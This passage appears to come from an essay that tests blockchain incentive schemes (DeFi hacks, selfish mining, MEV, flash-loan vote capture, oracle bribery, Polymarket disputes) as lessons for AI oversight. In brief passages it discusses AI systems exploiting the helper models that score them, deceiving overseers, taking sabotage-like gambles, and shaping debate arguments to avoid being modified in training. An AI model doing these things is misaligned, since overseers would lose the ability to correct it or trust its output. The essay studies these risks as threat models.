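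Problems with trading pools were the most common category among the attacks but almost absent from the audits. Wu and colleagues suggest that security-conscious projects may have learned to avoid the most common of these problems. Faults in internal accounts made up a larger share of the audit findings than of the attacks, perhaps because attackers are slower to notice them.

Not every case in the table is an incentive failure. The lending program Kashi, for example, made an ordinary mistake in the order of its steps. It checked whether a borrower could cover a loan before updating the exchange rate, so the check used an old rate.

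Wu and colleagues then assessed seven automated detectors. They ran five on all 276 attacks, and the best, SmartCat, caught 139, or 50.4 percent. SmartCat mainly examines the attacker's program rather than the victim's, so it is of little use for vetting a project before launch. For the other two, they relied on published results from a set of 95 attacks. One of those detectors caught 80 percent, but it works from transaction records and so recognizes most attacks only after they have happened.

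Two of the detectors used language models. GPTScan caught 134 attacks but raised false alarms on 54 of 441 sound applications. PMDetector caught 87 and raised 13 false alarms. They ran on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which are old models by late 2026, so the results are a poor guide to what current AI could find.

Some of the misses came from GPTScan's filter rather than its model's ability. The filter uses a fixed list of names and keywords to decide which parts of a program to send to the model. In one case, the faulty part had a name that wasn't on the list, so the model never received it. Detectors that depend on known patterns are vulnerable to attacks their designers didn't anticipate, as are the protocols they check.

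### Small projects and missing successes

One reply is that small, hurried projects account for most of these failures, and the loss figures support this. The median hack in the first half of 2026 cost about $219,000, according to TRM Labs, while a few huge thefts raised the average to $4.7 million. CertiK's *Hack3d H1 2026 Report* counted 204 incidents involving faulty code, with an average loss of about $740,000, and 33 involving compromised wallets, with an average loss of $13.5 million.

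Projects that hold a lot of money have also become harder to rob through their code. Protos' *Crypto hackers snatch over $1B in 68 incidents this year* noted that neither of the two largest thefts of April 2026, from Drift Protocol and Kelp DAO, exploited a smart contract. Flash-loan attacks were a dominant technique in 2020 but now make up a fraction of a percent of losses, according to figures from the security firm Immunefi in The Block's *Crypto hack losses fall below $1 billion in H1 2026*. Some of the DAOs in the ETH Zurich study were easy targets. Synthetify was inactive, and many people had lost interest in Indexed Finance before two attackers tried to take it over in 2023.

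This reply explains much of the count, but it doesn't show that the larger projects' rules are sound. Attackers may have stolen keys because that was easier than exploiting the contracts. If companies protect their keys better, some attackers may return to the contracts. The number of hacks TRM recorded also more than doubled, from 83 in the first half of 2025 to 207 in the first half of 2026. And a new incentive scheme for AI will start out like a small project, with a mechanism that few people have attacked, though its designers may have more time and money to check it.

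A second reply is that people report failures far more often than successes. The list of 754 incidents has no matching list of schemes that ran without trouble, and a mechanism that has worked for years, such as Bitcoin's, adds nothing to a count of attacks. Some schemes with no reported attacks are well designed, while others may never have held enough money to be worth attacking. An overseer therefore can't use these lists to estimate how likely a well-made scheme is to fail.

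The warning holds without an exact failure rate, but only if failures do a lot of harm. An agent that finds one loophole in a thousand attempts is a nuisance if an overseer can notice the loophole, close it and undo the harm, but a serious danger if the first success does permanent damage.

### Helpers that the overseen system can exploit

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from the research organisation FAR.AI, gives a similar warning based on machine learning rather than blockchains. Most plans for making a powerful AI system safe use a helper system to train or check it. For example, a helper may score the main system's answers, and training then makes high-scoring answers more likely. If the helper wrongly gives high scores to certain bad answers, training makes those answers more likely too. This can happen without the main system planning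 to cheat, because even a simple training procedure can find and strengthen behaviour that exploits the helper's errors.

The essay's best evidence comes from the board game Go. Researchers trained a program that won 97 percent of its games against a superhuman version of KataGo, a Go-playing AI. Training the program took less than 14 percent of the computing power used to train KataGo. So a helper can be extremely capable and still have weaknesses that a less capable opponent can exploit. The reply about small, hurried projects has little force here, because the researchers chose Go expecting its programs to be unusually hard to exploit, since the game is about withstanding an opponent.

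The essay rates the risk that the main system will exploit its helper as high for debate and other forms of scalable oversight. It rates the risk as low to medium for tools that only inspect a finished system, because the system gets no reward for fooling them. Some pressure to fool them remains, since developers may use the results to decide whether to change or stop the training. These ratings are subjective, as are the essay's odds on when AI systems will become hard to exploit in catastrophic ways: 20 percent before AI transforms society, 45 percent afterwards and 35 percent never.

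People can correct a helper's mistakes during training, which would weaken the argument. The essay accepts this but warns that the main system may find new weaknesses faster than people can fix them, or may learn to deceive the people too. It also says that robustness may improve as AI systems become more capable. It favors looking for methods that still work when some helpers are faulty.

The argument applies much less to a referee that isn't a trained model. A program that checks a digital signature, for example, has no learned blind spots. Debate depends on a person or a model to judge arguments, so the essay's concern applies to it directly.

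### What payoffs leave out

Even a scheme that nobody can cheat may reward the wrong things. *Cryptoeconomics as a Limitation on Governance* (Schneider, 2021) argues that economic incentives are too narrow a basis for governing a community. The paper is about blockchains, not AI. Since blockchains tie votes to money or computing power, people with more of either get more say, and they can use it to become richer.

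Schneider's other main concern is harm that the payoffs don't reflect. Bitcoin uses as much energy as a country, but the operators who help govern it may profit from ignoring the environmental cost. Companies also give more votes to larger shareholders, but governments can restrain them with taxes, labour rights and environmental rules. A blockchain that relies on incentives at every level has no such authority above it. Schneider wants political processes in which people can weigh interests that tokens don't measure.

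He also cites research suggesting that studying economics and business makes people more self-interested, so a system built on self-interest may change the people who use it. The research concerns people, but training an AI on payoffs alone may similarly shape what the AI pursues.

Schneider's examples include Bitcoin and Ethereum, so the reply about small projects doesn't help here either. A better reply is that incentives rarely have to be used alone. Blockchain communities have turned to politics when their rules failed. After the attack on The DAO, for example, most of Ethereum's community agreed to change the blockchain to undo the damage. Schneider himself thinks cryptoeconomics deserves more admiration for what it has accomplished.

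The people overseeing an AI could keep a similar power to step in and rewrite the rules. Schneider's objection would fully apply if they let the scheme's own rewards determine who holds that power, as DAOs do by letting people buy votes.

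## Can designers foresee the strategies open to participants?

A proof about an incentive scheme covers only the actions its authors thought to list. Early analysts of Bitcoin left out finishing a block and keeping it secret. Most analyses of how blockchains reach agreement left out the money a block's producer could make by rearranging other people's transactions. The designers of Beanstalk, a project on Ethereum, left out voters who borrow their votes for a few seconds.

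### Keeping a block secret

Bitcoin miners, the operators who add blocks, are supposed to publish each block as soon as they find it. Most miners belong to pools, which combine their computing power and share the rewards so that each member has a steadier income. Until 2013 the common view was that following Bitcoin's rules paid best, so that a pool with a fifth of the computing power would earn a fifth of the rewards and no minority could do better by cheating. Nakamoto's calculations dealt with an attacker who tries to reverse a payment.

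Eyal and Sirer (2013), in *Majority is not Enough*, described another way to cheat, which they called selfish mining. It exploits the rule that miners build on the longest chain they know of and abandon any shorter one:

1. The pool finds a block, keeps it secret and starts work on the next one. Everyone else is still competing to find a block that the pool already has.
2. If the pool finds a second block before the others find one, it has a comfortable lead and continues in secret. When the others get within one block of it, the pool publishes its whole chain. That chain is longer, so the network throws away the blocks the others have just found.
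3. If the others find a block while the pool is only one ahead, the pool publishes its own block at once. There are now two chains of equal length, and whichever gets the next block survives.

The pool wastes some of its own work when it loses a tie, but the honest miners can waste proportionally more. Whether the strategy pays depends on the pool's share of the computing power, α, and on the fraction of honest miners who build on the pool's block in a tie, γ. It pays a minority pool when

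α > (1 − γ) / (3 − 2γ).

If no honest miner builds on the pool's block, γ is 0 and the threshold is 1/3. If half of them do, γ is 1/2 and the threshold is (1/2)/2, or 1/4. If all of them do, the threshold is zero and a pool of any size gains. The table uses Eyal and Sirer's revenue formula to give the share of accepted blocks that pools of three sizes would earn. An honest pool would earn the percentage in the first column.

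| Pool's share of computing power | γ = 0 | γ = 1/2 | γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 13.0% | 18.2% | 23.5% |
| 30% | 27.3% | 32.7% | 38.1% |
| 40% | 48.4% | 52.6% | 56.7% |

Above the threshold, each member's income rises as the pool grows, so other miners have a reason to join. Eyal and Sirer warned that a selfish pool could grow this way until it had a majority and controlled Bitcoin. In 2013, some pools already had more than a quarter of the computing power, and at times more than a third. Eyal and Sirer also thought a well-connected pool could push γ close to 1 by spreading its blocks faster than its rivals could. They proposed that a miner who hears of two equally long chains should choose between them at random, which would fix γ at 1/2 and the threshold at 1/4.

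The collapse they feared has not happened. One reason may be that selfish mining costs money before it makes any. *Examining Attacks on Consensus and Incentive Systems in Proof-of-Work Blockchains* (2024), a review of the research, notes that the strategy brings no benefit until the network adjusts how hard blocks are to find. By Eyal and Sirer's formulas, when the pool has 40 percent of the power and γ is 0, only about 70 of every 100 blocks that miners find end up in the chain. The pool gets 34 of those, but would have had 40 by mining honestly. Its count rises to 48 only after the network makes blocks easier to find, so that 100 are again accepted in the usual time. Bitcoin makes this adjustment every 2,016 blocks, or about every two weeks. Some researchers cited in the review deny that selfish mining pays at all, because they think the models misdescribe Bitcoin and the way pools work.

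### Qubic's campaign on Monero

Researchers have rarely documented large-scale selfish mining, but one case came in August 2025. Qubic, a blockchain project that directs its miners' machines to outside tasks, began mining Monero, a currency designed for privacy. It advertised the campaign as a "51% takeover" and a demonstration of selfish mining.

Lee and Kim (2025) checked both claims in *Inside Qubic's Selfish Mining Campaign on Monero*. Monero's blocks don't show who mined them, so Lee and Kim identified Qubic's blocks from patterns in the data, records from Monero users who had monitored Qubic's network, and keys that Qubic later disclosed. Qubic had found 13,782 of the 58,944 blocks they observed, or 23.4 percent. Its share approached or passed half in a few short intervals, but never reached 51 percent over a whole day.

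Lee and Kim identified ten periods, 430 hours in all, in which Qubic was probably mining selfishly. Its share of the computing power averaged 28.3 percent in those periods. Its blocks tended to reach other miners late, so γ was close to zero and the threshold for profitable selfish mining was about a third of the computing power. The 2013 formula predicts that a pool of Qubic's size would get 24.6 percent of the accepted blocks. Qubic got 25.8 percent, more than predicted but less than the 28.3 percent it could have expected from honest mining.

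Monero adjusts its difficulty continually, so a selfish miner doesn't have to wait two weeks for mining to get easier. Qubic gained the equivalent of about 462 blocks from easier mining in the gaps between the ten periods. Even so, over the periods and gaps together it earned 11,045 blocks, about 4 percent fewer than the roughly 11,505 it would have earned by mining honestly.

In five of the ten periods its share was above a third, so the strategy could have been profitable. It gained in two of those periods and roughly broke even in two. In the remaining one it lost all 14 ties and several times mined two blocks that competed with each other, probably because its machines were badly coordinated.

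So the formula was a fair guide once somebody had thought of the strategy. But whether a repair helps can also depend on conditions its proposers didn't expect. If Monero's miners had chosen between tied chains at random, as Eyal and Sirer proposed for Bitcoin, γ would have risen from about zero to 1/2. By the same formula, a pool of Qubic's average size would then have won 30 percent of the blocks, turning its loss into a small profit.

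Qubic's reasons for continuing at a loss are less clear. Qubic said it sold the Monero it mined to pay its miners bonuses and to buy back and destroy some of its own tokens, and the campaign brought it a lot of attention. An attacker can also profit by damaging confidence in a currency, which researchers call a Goldfinger attack. But Lee and Kim found no lasting effect on Monero's price, which ended the period 1 percent lower, while Qubic's own token fell 43 percent. They could not rule out other benefits. A calculation based on mining rewards would have predicted that a pool in Qubic's position would stay honest, but Qubic did not, and Monero's other miners lost blocks as a result.

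The Monero users defending against Qubic improvised too, reconstructing some of its secret blocks and trying to publish them before Qubic did. Qubic responded by encrypting its messages and later by withholding the transactions needed to rebuild a block. Lee and Kim could not establish whether the users' efforts changed Qubic's earnings.

### Income from the order of transactions

Nakamoto argued that even an attacker with most of the computing power would do better by mining honestly, comparing the income from new coins with what the attacker could steal by reversing payments. This comparison is reasonable for a system that handles only payments, because the order of unrelated payments within a block seldom matters.

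The order of transactions on Ethereum is often worth money, which is why maximal extractable value (MEV) exists. Many people trade through smart contracts that act as exchanges, where each purchase can raise the price for the next buyer.

In August 2014, a year before Ethereum launched, a trader using the name pmcgoohan warned on Reddit that miners could place their own trades just before and after a customer's. *The Evolution of Maximal Extractable Value* (Mancino and Sevim, 2026) reports that Buterin replied and acknowledged the concern. *Maximal Extractable Value* (2025), a study by the European Union's securities regulator, ESMA, notes that people had discussed miners' privileged position as early as 2013. Ethereum still launched with miners free to choose the order of transactions.

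*Flash Boys 2.0* (Daian, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2019) named this income and made the first substantial measurement of it. In one of its examples, from November 2018, someone mistakenly offered to buy an obscure token at ten times the market price. Two trading bots detected that they could buy the token cheaply, sell it to this buyer and keep about 0.79 ether, then worth $267. Only the first to trade would profit, so they offered miners higher and higher fees, making 85 bids in under 14 seconds. The winner paid only about $5 because a miner accepted a bid made in the first five seconds.

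Daian and colleagues found at least $6 million in revenue, counting only trades in which the bot could not lose, and only on some exchanges. About 3.6 percent of blocks contained such a trade, rising to 6.3 percent from January 2019 onward. Most of the sums were small, but a pricing error at one exchange allowed a trade worth 101.6 ether in one block. The miner's reward for that block was 3 ether, and the ordinary fees were 0.022 ether.

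A block like that weakens the incentive to extend the chain. A rival miner could earn 3 ether by adding the next block, or more than 100 by replacing the last one and taking the trade for itself. Researchers had expected fees to cause this problem in Bitcoin only when the block reward had almost disappeared, around 2140. Daian and colleagues argued that Ethereum already faced it.

They also calculated when rewriting a whole day of trading might be profitable. In March 2019, renting enough computing power would have cost about $1.78 million. If a token had tripled in price from $1 to $3 that day, and people had traded $1 million of it at the lower price, an attacker who took the buyer's side of every trade would have gained $2 million, for a profit of about $220,000. Adding this one source of income reversed Nakamoto's conclusion, although the attack was hypothetical.

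Current estimates of MEV are far higher than $6 million, though they measure different things. ESMA collected figures from Flashbots, which develops MEV software, and from the data firms EigenPhi and Sorella Labs. In *Order Flow Exclusivity and Value Extraction Mechanisms*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured what traders paid builders, the specialists who now assemble most of Ethereum's blocks.

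| Source | Period | What it counts | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flashbots | September 2022 to June 2024 | Validators' income from their blocks, including ordinary tips | 526,207 ether, about $1.1 billion |
| EigenPhi | December 2022 to January 2025 | Traders' revenue from MEV | $963 million |
| Sorella Labs | From September 2022 | Traders' revenue, including trades with outside exchanges | $1.26 billion |
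| Zhang and colleagues | September 2023 to August 2025 | Tips and direct payments to builders from token trades | 397,904 ether |

The last figure comes to roughly 200,000 ether a year, or a little over $400 million at the rate ESMA used to convert Flashbots' total. It includes some ordinary tips but excludes any profit the traders kept. Token trades made up 17 percent of the transactions in the period but produced 79 percent of the builders' income. EBA and ESMA (2025), the European Union's banking and securities regulators, cite estimates of $1.1 billion to $3 billion in MEV profits on Ethereum since 2020.

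All these totals probably miss a good deal. If a trader buys a token on Ethereum and sells it on a private exchange, the public record shows only an ordinary purchase. *Measuring CEX-DEX Extracted Value and Searcher Profitability* estimates that 19 traders made $233.8 million from such trades in 19 months.

Not all MEV is harmful. Traders who buy a token where it is cheap and sell it where it is expensive bring its prices closer together, and ESMA puts revenue from this at an average of $20.2 million a month. In a sandwich attack, a trader buys just before a user's purchase and sells just after it, so the user pays more. These attacks brought in another $16.8 million a month. Flashbots' total equals only about 0.12 percent of the value traded on Ethereum's exchanges over the same period.

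But averages can mislead when exceptional blocks pose the danger. After Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, MEV revenue rose by about 8,000 percent in three days. A designer who had tested Ethereum's incentives against an ordinary day's income would have missed a rise this large. Fixes since then have changed who receives this revenue without eliminating it.

### A vote won with borrowed money

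DAOs that give votes to token holders usually assume that anyone with enough tokens to win a vote has spent a lot on them and would lose money if the project failed. This is fairly sound for a buyer, who pays trading fees and bears the risk that the price will fall. It is weaker for a borrower, who can return the tokens whatever their price. Ordinary lenders at least require collateral, which flash loans do not.

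Beanstalk issued a stablecoin, a token meant to keep a steady price. Its emergency function let a two-thirds majority carry out a proposal immediately. On April 17, 2022, an attacker used a flash loan of about $1 billion to gain that majority, then executed a malicious proposal and repaid the loan in the same transaction. Feichtinger and colleagues put the damage at about $182 million and the attacker's profit at about $76 million.

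The lender's rules worked, since it got its money back, and Beanstalk counted the votes correctly. Hu and Ruan argue that attackers increasingly exploit mismatches like this, where one system relies on another for something the other never guaranteed. A flash loan guarantees only that the borrower will repay. Beanstalk needed its voters to have a lasting interest in the project, but its rules didn't check for that.

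The defence is simple, and many projects already used it. They waited a set number of blocks after a proposal before recording how many tokens each voter held. By then, anyone who had used a flash loan would have returned the tokens.

This rules out only the cheapest way to gain votes. Two attackers tried to take over the DAO Indexed Finance in November 2023. The first bought tokens on the open market over ten hours, and members narrowly voted down the attacker's proposal. The members then proposed to lock the remaining funds so that nobody, including themselves, could ever use them. A second attacker arrived six days later with more tokens, but the members' proposal was due to take effect first, so the attacker settled for about $10,000 and withdrew. The threat to lock the funds worked, but Feichtinger and colleagues conclude that luck played a part in the outcome, because the first attacker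 had bought too few tokens.

People could foresee all these strategies. A trader described MEV before Ethereum launched, the defence against flash loans was in use before the attack on Beanstalk, and Eyal and Sirer published selfish mining twelve years before Qubic's campaign. With MEV and Beanstalk, the difficulty was getting the knowledge to the people who set the rules and persuading them to act on it. An overseer of AI could reduce that difficulty by inviting outsiders to attack a scheme before relying on it. Selfish mining is a less reassuring example, because most people missed it for about five years even though Bitcoin's rules were short and public.

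### Contracts for an agent with unknown actions

The economist Gabriel Carroll proved in 2015 that when an employer can't list everything a worker might do, the best contract is linear, meaning that it pays the worker a fixed share of what they produce. It is best in the worst case, because it guarantees the employer more than any other contract could, whatever else the worker turns out to be able to do.

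An invented example shows why. A client who knows of only one method for a job hires a contractor. The method produces $100 of value and costs the contractor $25 in effort. The client offers a bonus of $26 if the value reaches $100 and nothing otherwise. If the contractor uses this method, it gains $1 and the client keeps $74. But the contractor may also know a careless method that takes no effort and produces $100 one time in twenty and nothing otherwise. The careless method earns the contractor more, $1.30 on average, but reduces the client's average income to $3.70.

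Now suppose the client offers half of whatever the contractor produces. The known method earns the contractor $25 ($50 minus $25 in effort), while the careless one earns an average of $2.50, so the contractor does the job properly. The client is also protected against methods it has never heard of. The contractor will switch to another method only if that method earns the contractor at least $25. Because the contractor receives half the value, the method must produce at least $50 on average, which leaves the client at least $25. The best share is the square root of the known cost divided by the known value, which here is √(25/100), or half.

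The result is attractive for overseeing a more capable AI because the client doesn't need to understand the contractor's methods. But the UK AI Security Institute points out that the result assumes the contractor can't do anything that could severely harm the client, such as corporate sabotage. Anyone overseeing AI has to account for such actions.

In the example, suppose the contractor finds a gamble that takes no effort and has a 60 percent chance of producing $100 and a 40 percent chance of destroying $1,000 of the client's property. If the contract can't make the contractor pay for losses, the gamble earns the contractor $30 on average, which is more than the $25 from honest work. The client loses $370 on average. Raising the contractor's share above 62.5 percent would deter this gamble, but no share would deter one with a 99 percent chance of producing $100 and a 1 percent chance of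 ruin.

A fixed share also protects only what the contract measures. Bitcoin pays miners in proportion to the blocks the network accepts, which resembles a linear contract. But when the pool described earlier, with 40 percent of the computing power, mines selfishly, its income eventually rises by about a fifth even though its work becomes less useful, and the network discards 30 percent of the blocks that miners find.

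### Proofs about AI oversight

Bergemann and colleagues' results require the designer to know every possible type of agent, so the theorem does not cover an AI with an ability nobody considered, however large the rewards and penalties. In their example of a weak monitor, the actor can only choose a number. If it could also alter the record of that number, the guarantee of a perfect result would no longer apply.

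An analysis can also leave out something the agent wants, as the analyses that ignored MEV did. Analyses of debate usually assume that each AI system tries to win. The UK AI Security Institute asks what happens if a system knows it is in training and wants to avoid being modified. It might choose its arguments for their effect on its future training, even if that meant losing the debate. A proof that honesty is the best way to win would not apply to that system.

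A designer can make a proof fit the agent better by proving the result for a larger set of actions, as Carroll did, or by restricting the agent to the actions the proof covers. Delayed vote counting, for example, stops participants from voting with tokens borrowed through flash loans. An overseer can do something similar by running an AI without internet access or capping its spending. The proof then applies only if the restrictions hold, which depends on computer security.

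An overseer can test the restrictions with a control evaluation, in which one team plays the part of a misaligned AI and tries to cause harm while another tries to prevent it. This can reveal actions the designers missed, but a failed attempt shows only that this team found no way around the restrictions.

Restrictions can also rule out useful methods. If the client in the example could be sure the contractor had only the known method, it could pay just over $25 and keep almost $75, instead of settling for a guarantee of $25. But it would lose the benefit of any better method the contractor might have found, and people often want a capable AI because it may find one. The UK AI Security Institute lists how best to trade a lower chance of severe harm against a less useful model as an open problem.

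## Can a scheme reward truth that it cannot observe?

Even a designer who has thought of every strategy may be unable to tell a true answer from a false one. The scheme can then only compare answers with each other. It rewards people or models for agreeing, and its designer hopes they will agree on the truth.

### SchellingCoin

*SchellingCoin* (Buterin, 2014) uses a puzzle about two prisoners in separate rooms to explain why this might work. Guards give each prisoner the same list of eight numbers, including 14237, 59049 and 100000, and will free both if they pick the same one. Most people pick 100000, because it stands out and they expect the other prisoner to notice this too. Economists call such an answer a Schelling point, after Thomas Schelling.

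Buterin argued that for a factual question, the truth is probably the strongest Schelling point. Detectives rely on this when they question suspects separately. Suspects who tell the truth will give matching stories, while liars have to hit on the same lie. He proposed an oracle that would use the same principle to find the price of ether in dollars:

1. Each participant submits a hash of its answer, which commits it to the answer without revealing it.
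2. In the next block, participants reveal their answers, and the program ignores any that don't match their hashes.
3. The program sorts the answers and rewards everyone between the 25th and 75th percentiles.

A group could use the same method to report the temperature in Berlin or the result of a long computation. To save money, the group could check only a random 1 percent of a computation that one computer had done in full.

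Buterin saw that anyone with more than half the votes can set the answer. He also saw that someone with 49 percent could announce a false answer in advance, and others might copy it for fear of ending up in the minority. In theory, even a participant with 1 percent could do this by offering a tiny bonus to anyone who went along. Buterin thought this absurd in practice, because people don't reason that far and would find it very hard to abandon the truth all at once.

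He also worried that if most participants would profit from a slightly higher price, each might raise their answer a little and still land in the middle half. Rounding the price to two significant digits would make this harder. So would naming the exact exchange and minute, but then everyone would depend on that exchange.

### A bribe that costs nothing

Ten months later the computer scientist Andrew Miller found a stronger version of the bonus. Buterin (2015) described it in *The P + epsilon Attack* and called the problem fundamental. Each voter who sides with the majority earns a reward, P. A briber promises to pay P plus a little more, epsilon, to anyone who votes for the false answer, but only if the false answer loses.

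Suppose that it rained, that P is $10 and that the briber offers $11. The table shows one voter's payoff.

| | Most others vote "rain" | Most others vote "dry" |
|---|---|---|
| Votes "rain" (true) | $10 | $0 |
| Votes "dry" (false) | $11, from the briber | $10, from the scheme |

Voting "dry" now pays more whatever the others do, so it is a dominant strategy. If every voter chooses the option that pays more, "dry" wins and the briber owes nothing. The gambler in the earlier rain example had to pay for every false vote, but this briber only has to convince voters that the money is there, for example by locking it in a smart contract. With 100 voters, at most 49 can vote "dry" and still lose, so $539 would cover the promise.

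Buterin discussed three defences. The simplest, which he credited to Paul Sztorc, requires voters to make large deposits and takes more from the minority the closer the vote is. If a voter could lose a $100 deposit as well as the $10 reward, the briber would have to offer more than $110 and would need about $5,400 in reserve instead of $539. A successful bribe would still cost nothing, but fewer people would have enough money to offer it.

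Another defence lets the voters in the next round decide who deserved a reward in this one. A briber would then have to corrupt every later round too. But if the briber actually paid to corrupt one future round, voters in all the earlier rounds would expect it and have a reason to vote the briber's way.

Voters could also try to take the briber's money. If 51 of them vote "rain" and 49 vote "dry", the truth wins and the group collects $1,049, compared with $1,000 if everyone had voted honestly. But each of the 51 would earn more by switching, and if they all do, "dry" wins and the briber pays nobody.

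Buterin pointed out that Bitcoin has the same weakness. The block reward was then 25 coins, so an attacker could have promised 25.01 to anyone who worked on its version of the chain, payable only if that version lost. Bitcoin has survived anyway. He suggested that enough people may act honestly for their own reasons that an attacker can't count on winning, and it would have to pay the bribes if it lost. This protection would be weaker among AI agents if they follow payoffs more consistently than people do, as Bergemann and colleagues expect.

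### Token holders as judges

Polymarket, a website where people bet on events with cryptocurrency, shows how such votes work with large sums at stake. It uses an oracle called UMA to settle most of its markets. Someone proposes an outcome and posts a bond, typically $750. The outcome stands unless somebody posts an equal bond to challenge it within a set period, which ranges from two hours to two days. A challenge can lead to a vote by people who have staked UMA's token. They submit sealed votes, reveal them later, and lose some of their stake if they voted for the losing side. An outcome needs 65 percent of the votes to win.

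Few questions get that far. *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I* (Nechepurenko, 2026) counted 1,604 disputes among 159,447 proposals, or about 1 percent. *The Oracle Is Not Enough* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,323 UMA votes from before June 2026. In 54 percent of them, the voters ruled only that it was too early to decide.

In *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026) offer some evidence that the votes usually follow the public facts. They asked five language models to rule on 259 disputes, using only information available before each vote ended. The best model agreed with UMA in 232 cases, or 89.6 percent. The models had no tokens or bets, so this level of agreement would be surprising if voters often ignored the evidence. In the other 27 cases, the comparison can't show whether the model or the voters were wrong. The models and the voters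 may also have relied on the same news reports.

### The Ukraine minerals market

In March 2025, UMA's voters wrongly decided that Ukraine had agreed to a mineral deal with the United States. The two countries had reached no agreement, but a market on whether Ukraine would agree before April, with about $7 million in trading volume, paid out on "Yes".

A large token holder came under suspicion. ForkLog, citing the journalist Colin Wu, reported that one person had cast 5 million tokens through three accounts, making up 25 percent of the votes. The threshold was 65 percent, so other voters must have supplied at least 40 percent of the votes. Some of them may have feared ending up in the minority, as Buterin's 2014 essay predicted. *SoK: Market Microstructure for Decentralized Prediction Markets* (2025) cites this market as an example of a large holder's position deterring others from voting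 truthfully.

Money doesn't fully explain the vote. According to a CoinDesk story, *Polymarket Suffers UMA Governance Attack After Rouge Actor Becomes Top-5 Token Staker*, the market's biggest winner made about $55,000, while the large holder it identified had tokens that would have cost more than $2 million. That holder would have lost more than $55,000 if the token's price had fallen by 3 percent.

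*Governance Attack Strikes Polymarket* (2025) also relays a less sinister explanation from a user of the social network X, who claimed that voters had submitted sealed "Yes" votes before Polymarket clarified its rules and then revealed them to avoid a penalty. If this is right, the sealed ballot, which is meant to stop voters from copying one another, also stopped them from correcting a mistake.

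Polymarket said afterwards that it would build systems and monitoring to prevent a repeat, according to The Defiant's *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves*. But it also defended the voting process, as CoinDesk's *Polymarket, UMA Communities Lock Horns After $7M Ukraine Bet Resolves* (2025) reported.

### Questions without an obvious answer

SchellingCoin depends on the truth standing out, but sometimes the question is so vague that no answer does. One market drew $242 million on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit between May 22 and June 30, 2025. In June he attended a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers. The BBC, PBS and *The New York Times* called the outfit a suit, according to Bankless. Others objected that he wore no tie and that the pieces didn't match.

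The question went through three disputes. According to Polymarket Guide's *Market Resolution and Response*, at least 92 percent of the voting power went against "Yes" each time. The market settled as "No" on July 8, and traders who had bet on "Yes" accused the voters of manipulation.

The scheme pays voters for agreeing, so even a majority of this size may not be strong evidence. An identical market in May had settled as "No", though Zelensky had worn a similar outfit then. A voter who thought the outfit was a suit could expect others to follow that precedent, and would have lost money by voting "Yes". Nearly everyone may have believed "No", or many may have voted that way only because they predicted that others would.

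Unlike Buterin's prisoners, the voters can also talk to each other. Bloomberg Law's *Millions on Polymarket Decided by Anonymous Crypto Holders* (2025) describes anonymous traders arguing over outcomes in an online chatroom. Discussion can reveal evidence, but it also lets people find out which answer is likely to win.

UMA's co-founder, Hart Lambur, told DL News that he had seen no evidence of collusion. He argued that token holders want their tokens to gain value, and that the tokens would be worthless if people thought the system was rigged. Liu and colleagues answer that this loss in token value is unrelated to what someone could gain from one market and does nothing for the traders who lost. A fall in the token's price would also make the next attack cheaper. By late 2025, five wallets controlled 45.6 percent of UMA's votes and thirteen controlled more than 65 percent, enough to decide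 any outcome if they voted together.

Liu and colleagues compared the amount of money in 3,029 disputed markets with the value of the tokens that could vote on them. In 24 markets, or about 0.8 percent, a manipulator could have gained more than the value of the stake needed to control the vote. That estimate assumes the manipulator could capture all the money in the market, which would be difficult. But it also assumes that voters who pushed through a false outcome would lose their stake. UMA's rules define the winning vote as correct, so those voters would keep it.

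They propose letting anyone who posts a bond appeal to a trusted reviewer, who could take the stake of people who voted for a false outcome. This would bring back an authority that can recognize the truth, but only for the few cases that people appeal. It would not help with the suit market, because Liu and colleagues exclude ambiguous questions. Those questions have no correct answer, so punishing voters for getting them wrong would be unfair.

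Polymarket does try to remove ambiguity while people are betting. Nechepurenko counted 1,549 official clarifications of its questions. Yet disputes over wording have continued:

- In December 2025 token holders voted on a $59 million market about Polymarket itself. It asked whether the company would launch its US platform that year, and the company had opened the platform only to a small group of testers, according to Bloomberg Law's *Polymarket Is Struggling With a $59 Million Bet About Itself* (2025).
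- In June 2026 a $345 million market on peace with Iran stalled over whether an interim agreement counted as "permanent", as Dina (2026), in *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree*, reported.
- Another 2026 market asked about a sale of bitcoin by the company Strategy. The sale took place before the deadline, but the company announced it afterwards. Traders sued Polymarket after the market settled as "No".

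In *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines*, Vigna (July 2026) reported on a lawsuit alleging that Polymarket's way of determining the truth can be manipulated.

### Limiting who may propose an answer

UMA's main change after the disputes of 2025 was a new contract that lets Polymarket choose who may propose outcomes. UMA's token holders approved it on August 6, as The Block's *UMA’s oracle update to limit Polymarket resolution proposals to whitelisted parties* reported. Anyone can still challenge a proposal, and token holders still have the final vote.

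UMA's *Improving Oracle Efficiency with Managed Proposers* (2025) attributed many bad proposals to newcomers. Some people had encouraged newcomers to propose wrong answers in order to challenge those answers and profit. The first list of approved proposers had 37 addresses. These addresses had made 96 percent of proposals in the previous three months, and their proposals were 99.7 percent accurate, compared with 85.8 percent for everyone else's.

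At those rates, every 10,000 proposals would include about 29 wrong answers from approved addresses and about 57 from everyone else. If approved proposers had made all the proposals with the same accuracy, errors would have fallen by about 65 percent. UMA's *Managed Proposers Update* (2025) reported that errors fell by 59 percent in the first month, and disputes by 68 percent.

The change therefore seems to have done what UMA wanted, but it also concentrated the work of making proposals. Nechepurenko found that a single address made 66 percent of proposals in September 2025 and 45 percent in November, by which time the list had grown to 177 addresses. Risk Labs, which develops UMA, manages the list at its own discretion, according to UMA's *Default Proposer Whitelist*. Risk Labs and Polymarket can also jointly change the contract, as UMA's *UMIP-189* explains.

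Critics quoted by Polymarket Guide argued that the disputes come from unclear rules rather than from letting anyone propose an outcome. The Ukraine and suit markets partly support this view, because token holders decided both by vote and the new contract doesn't change that vote.

### Augur and Kleros

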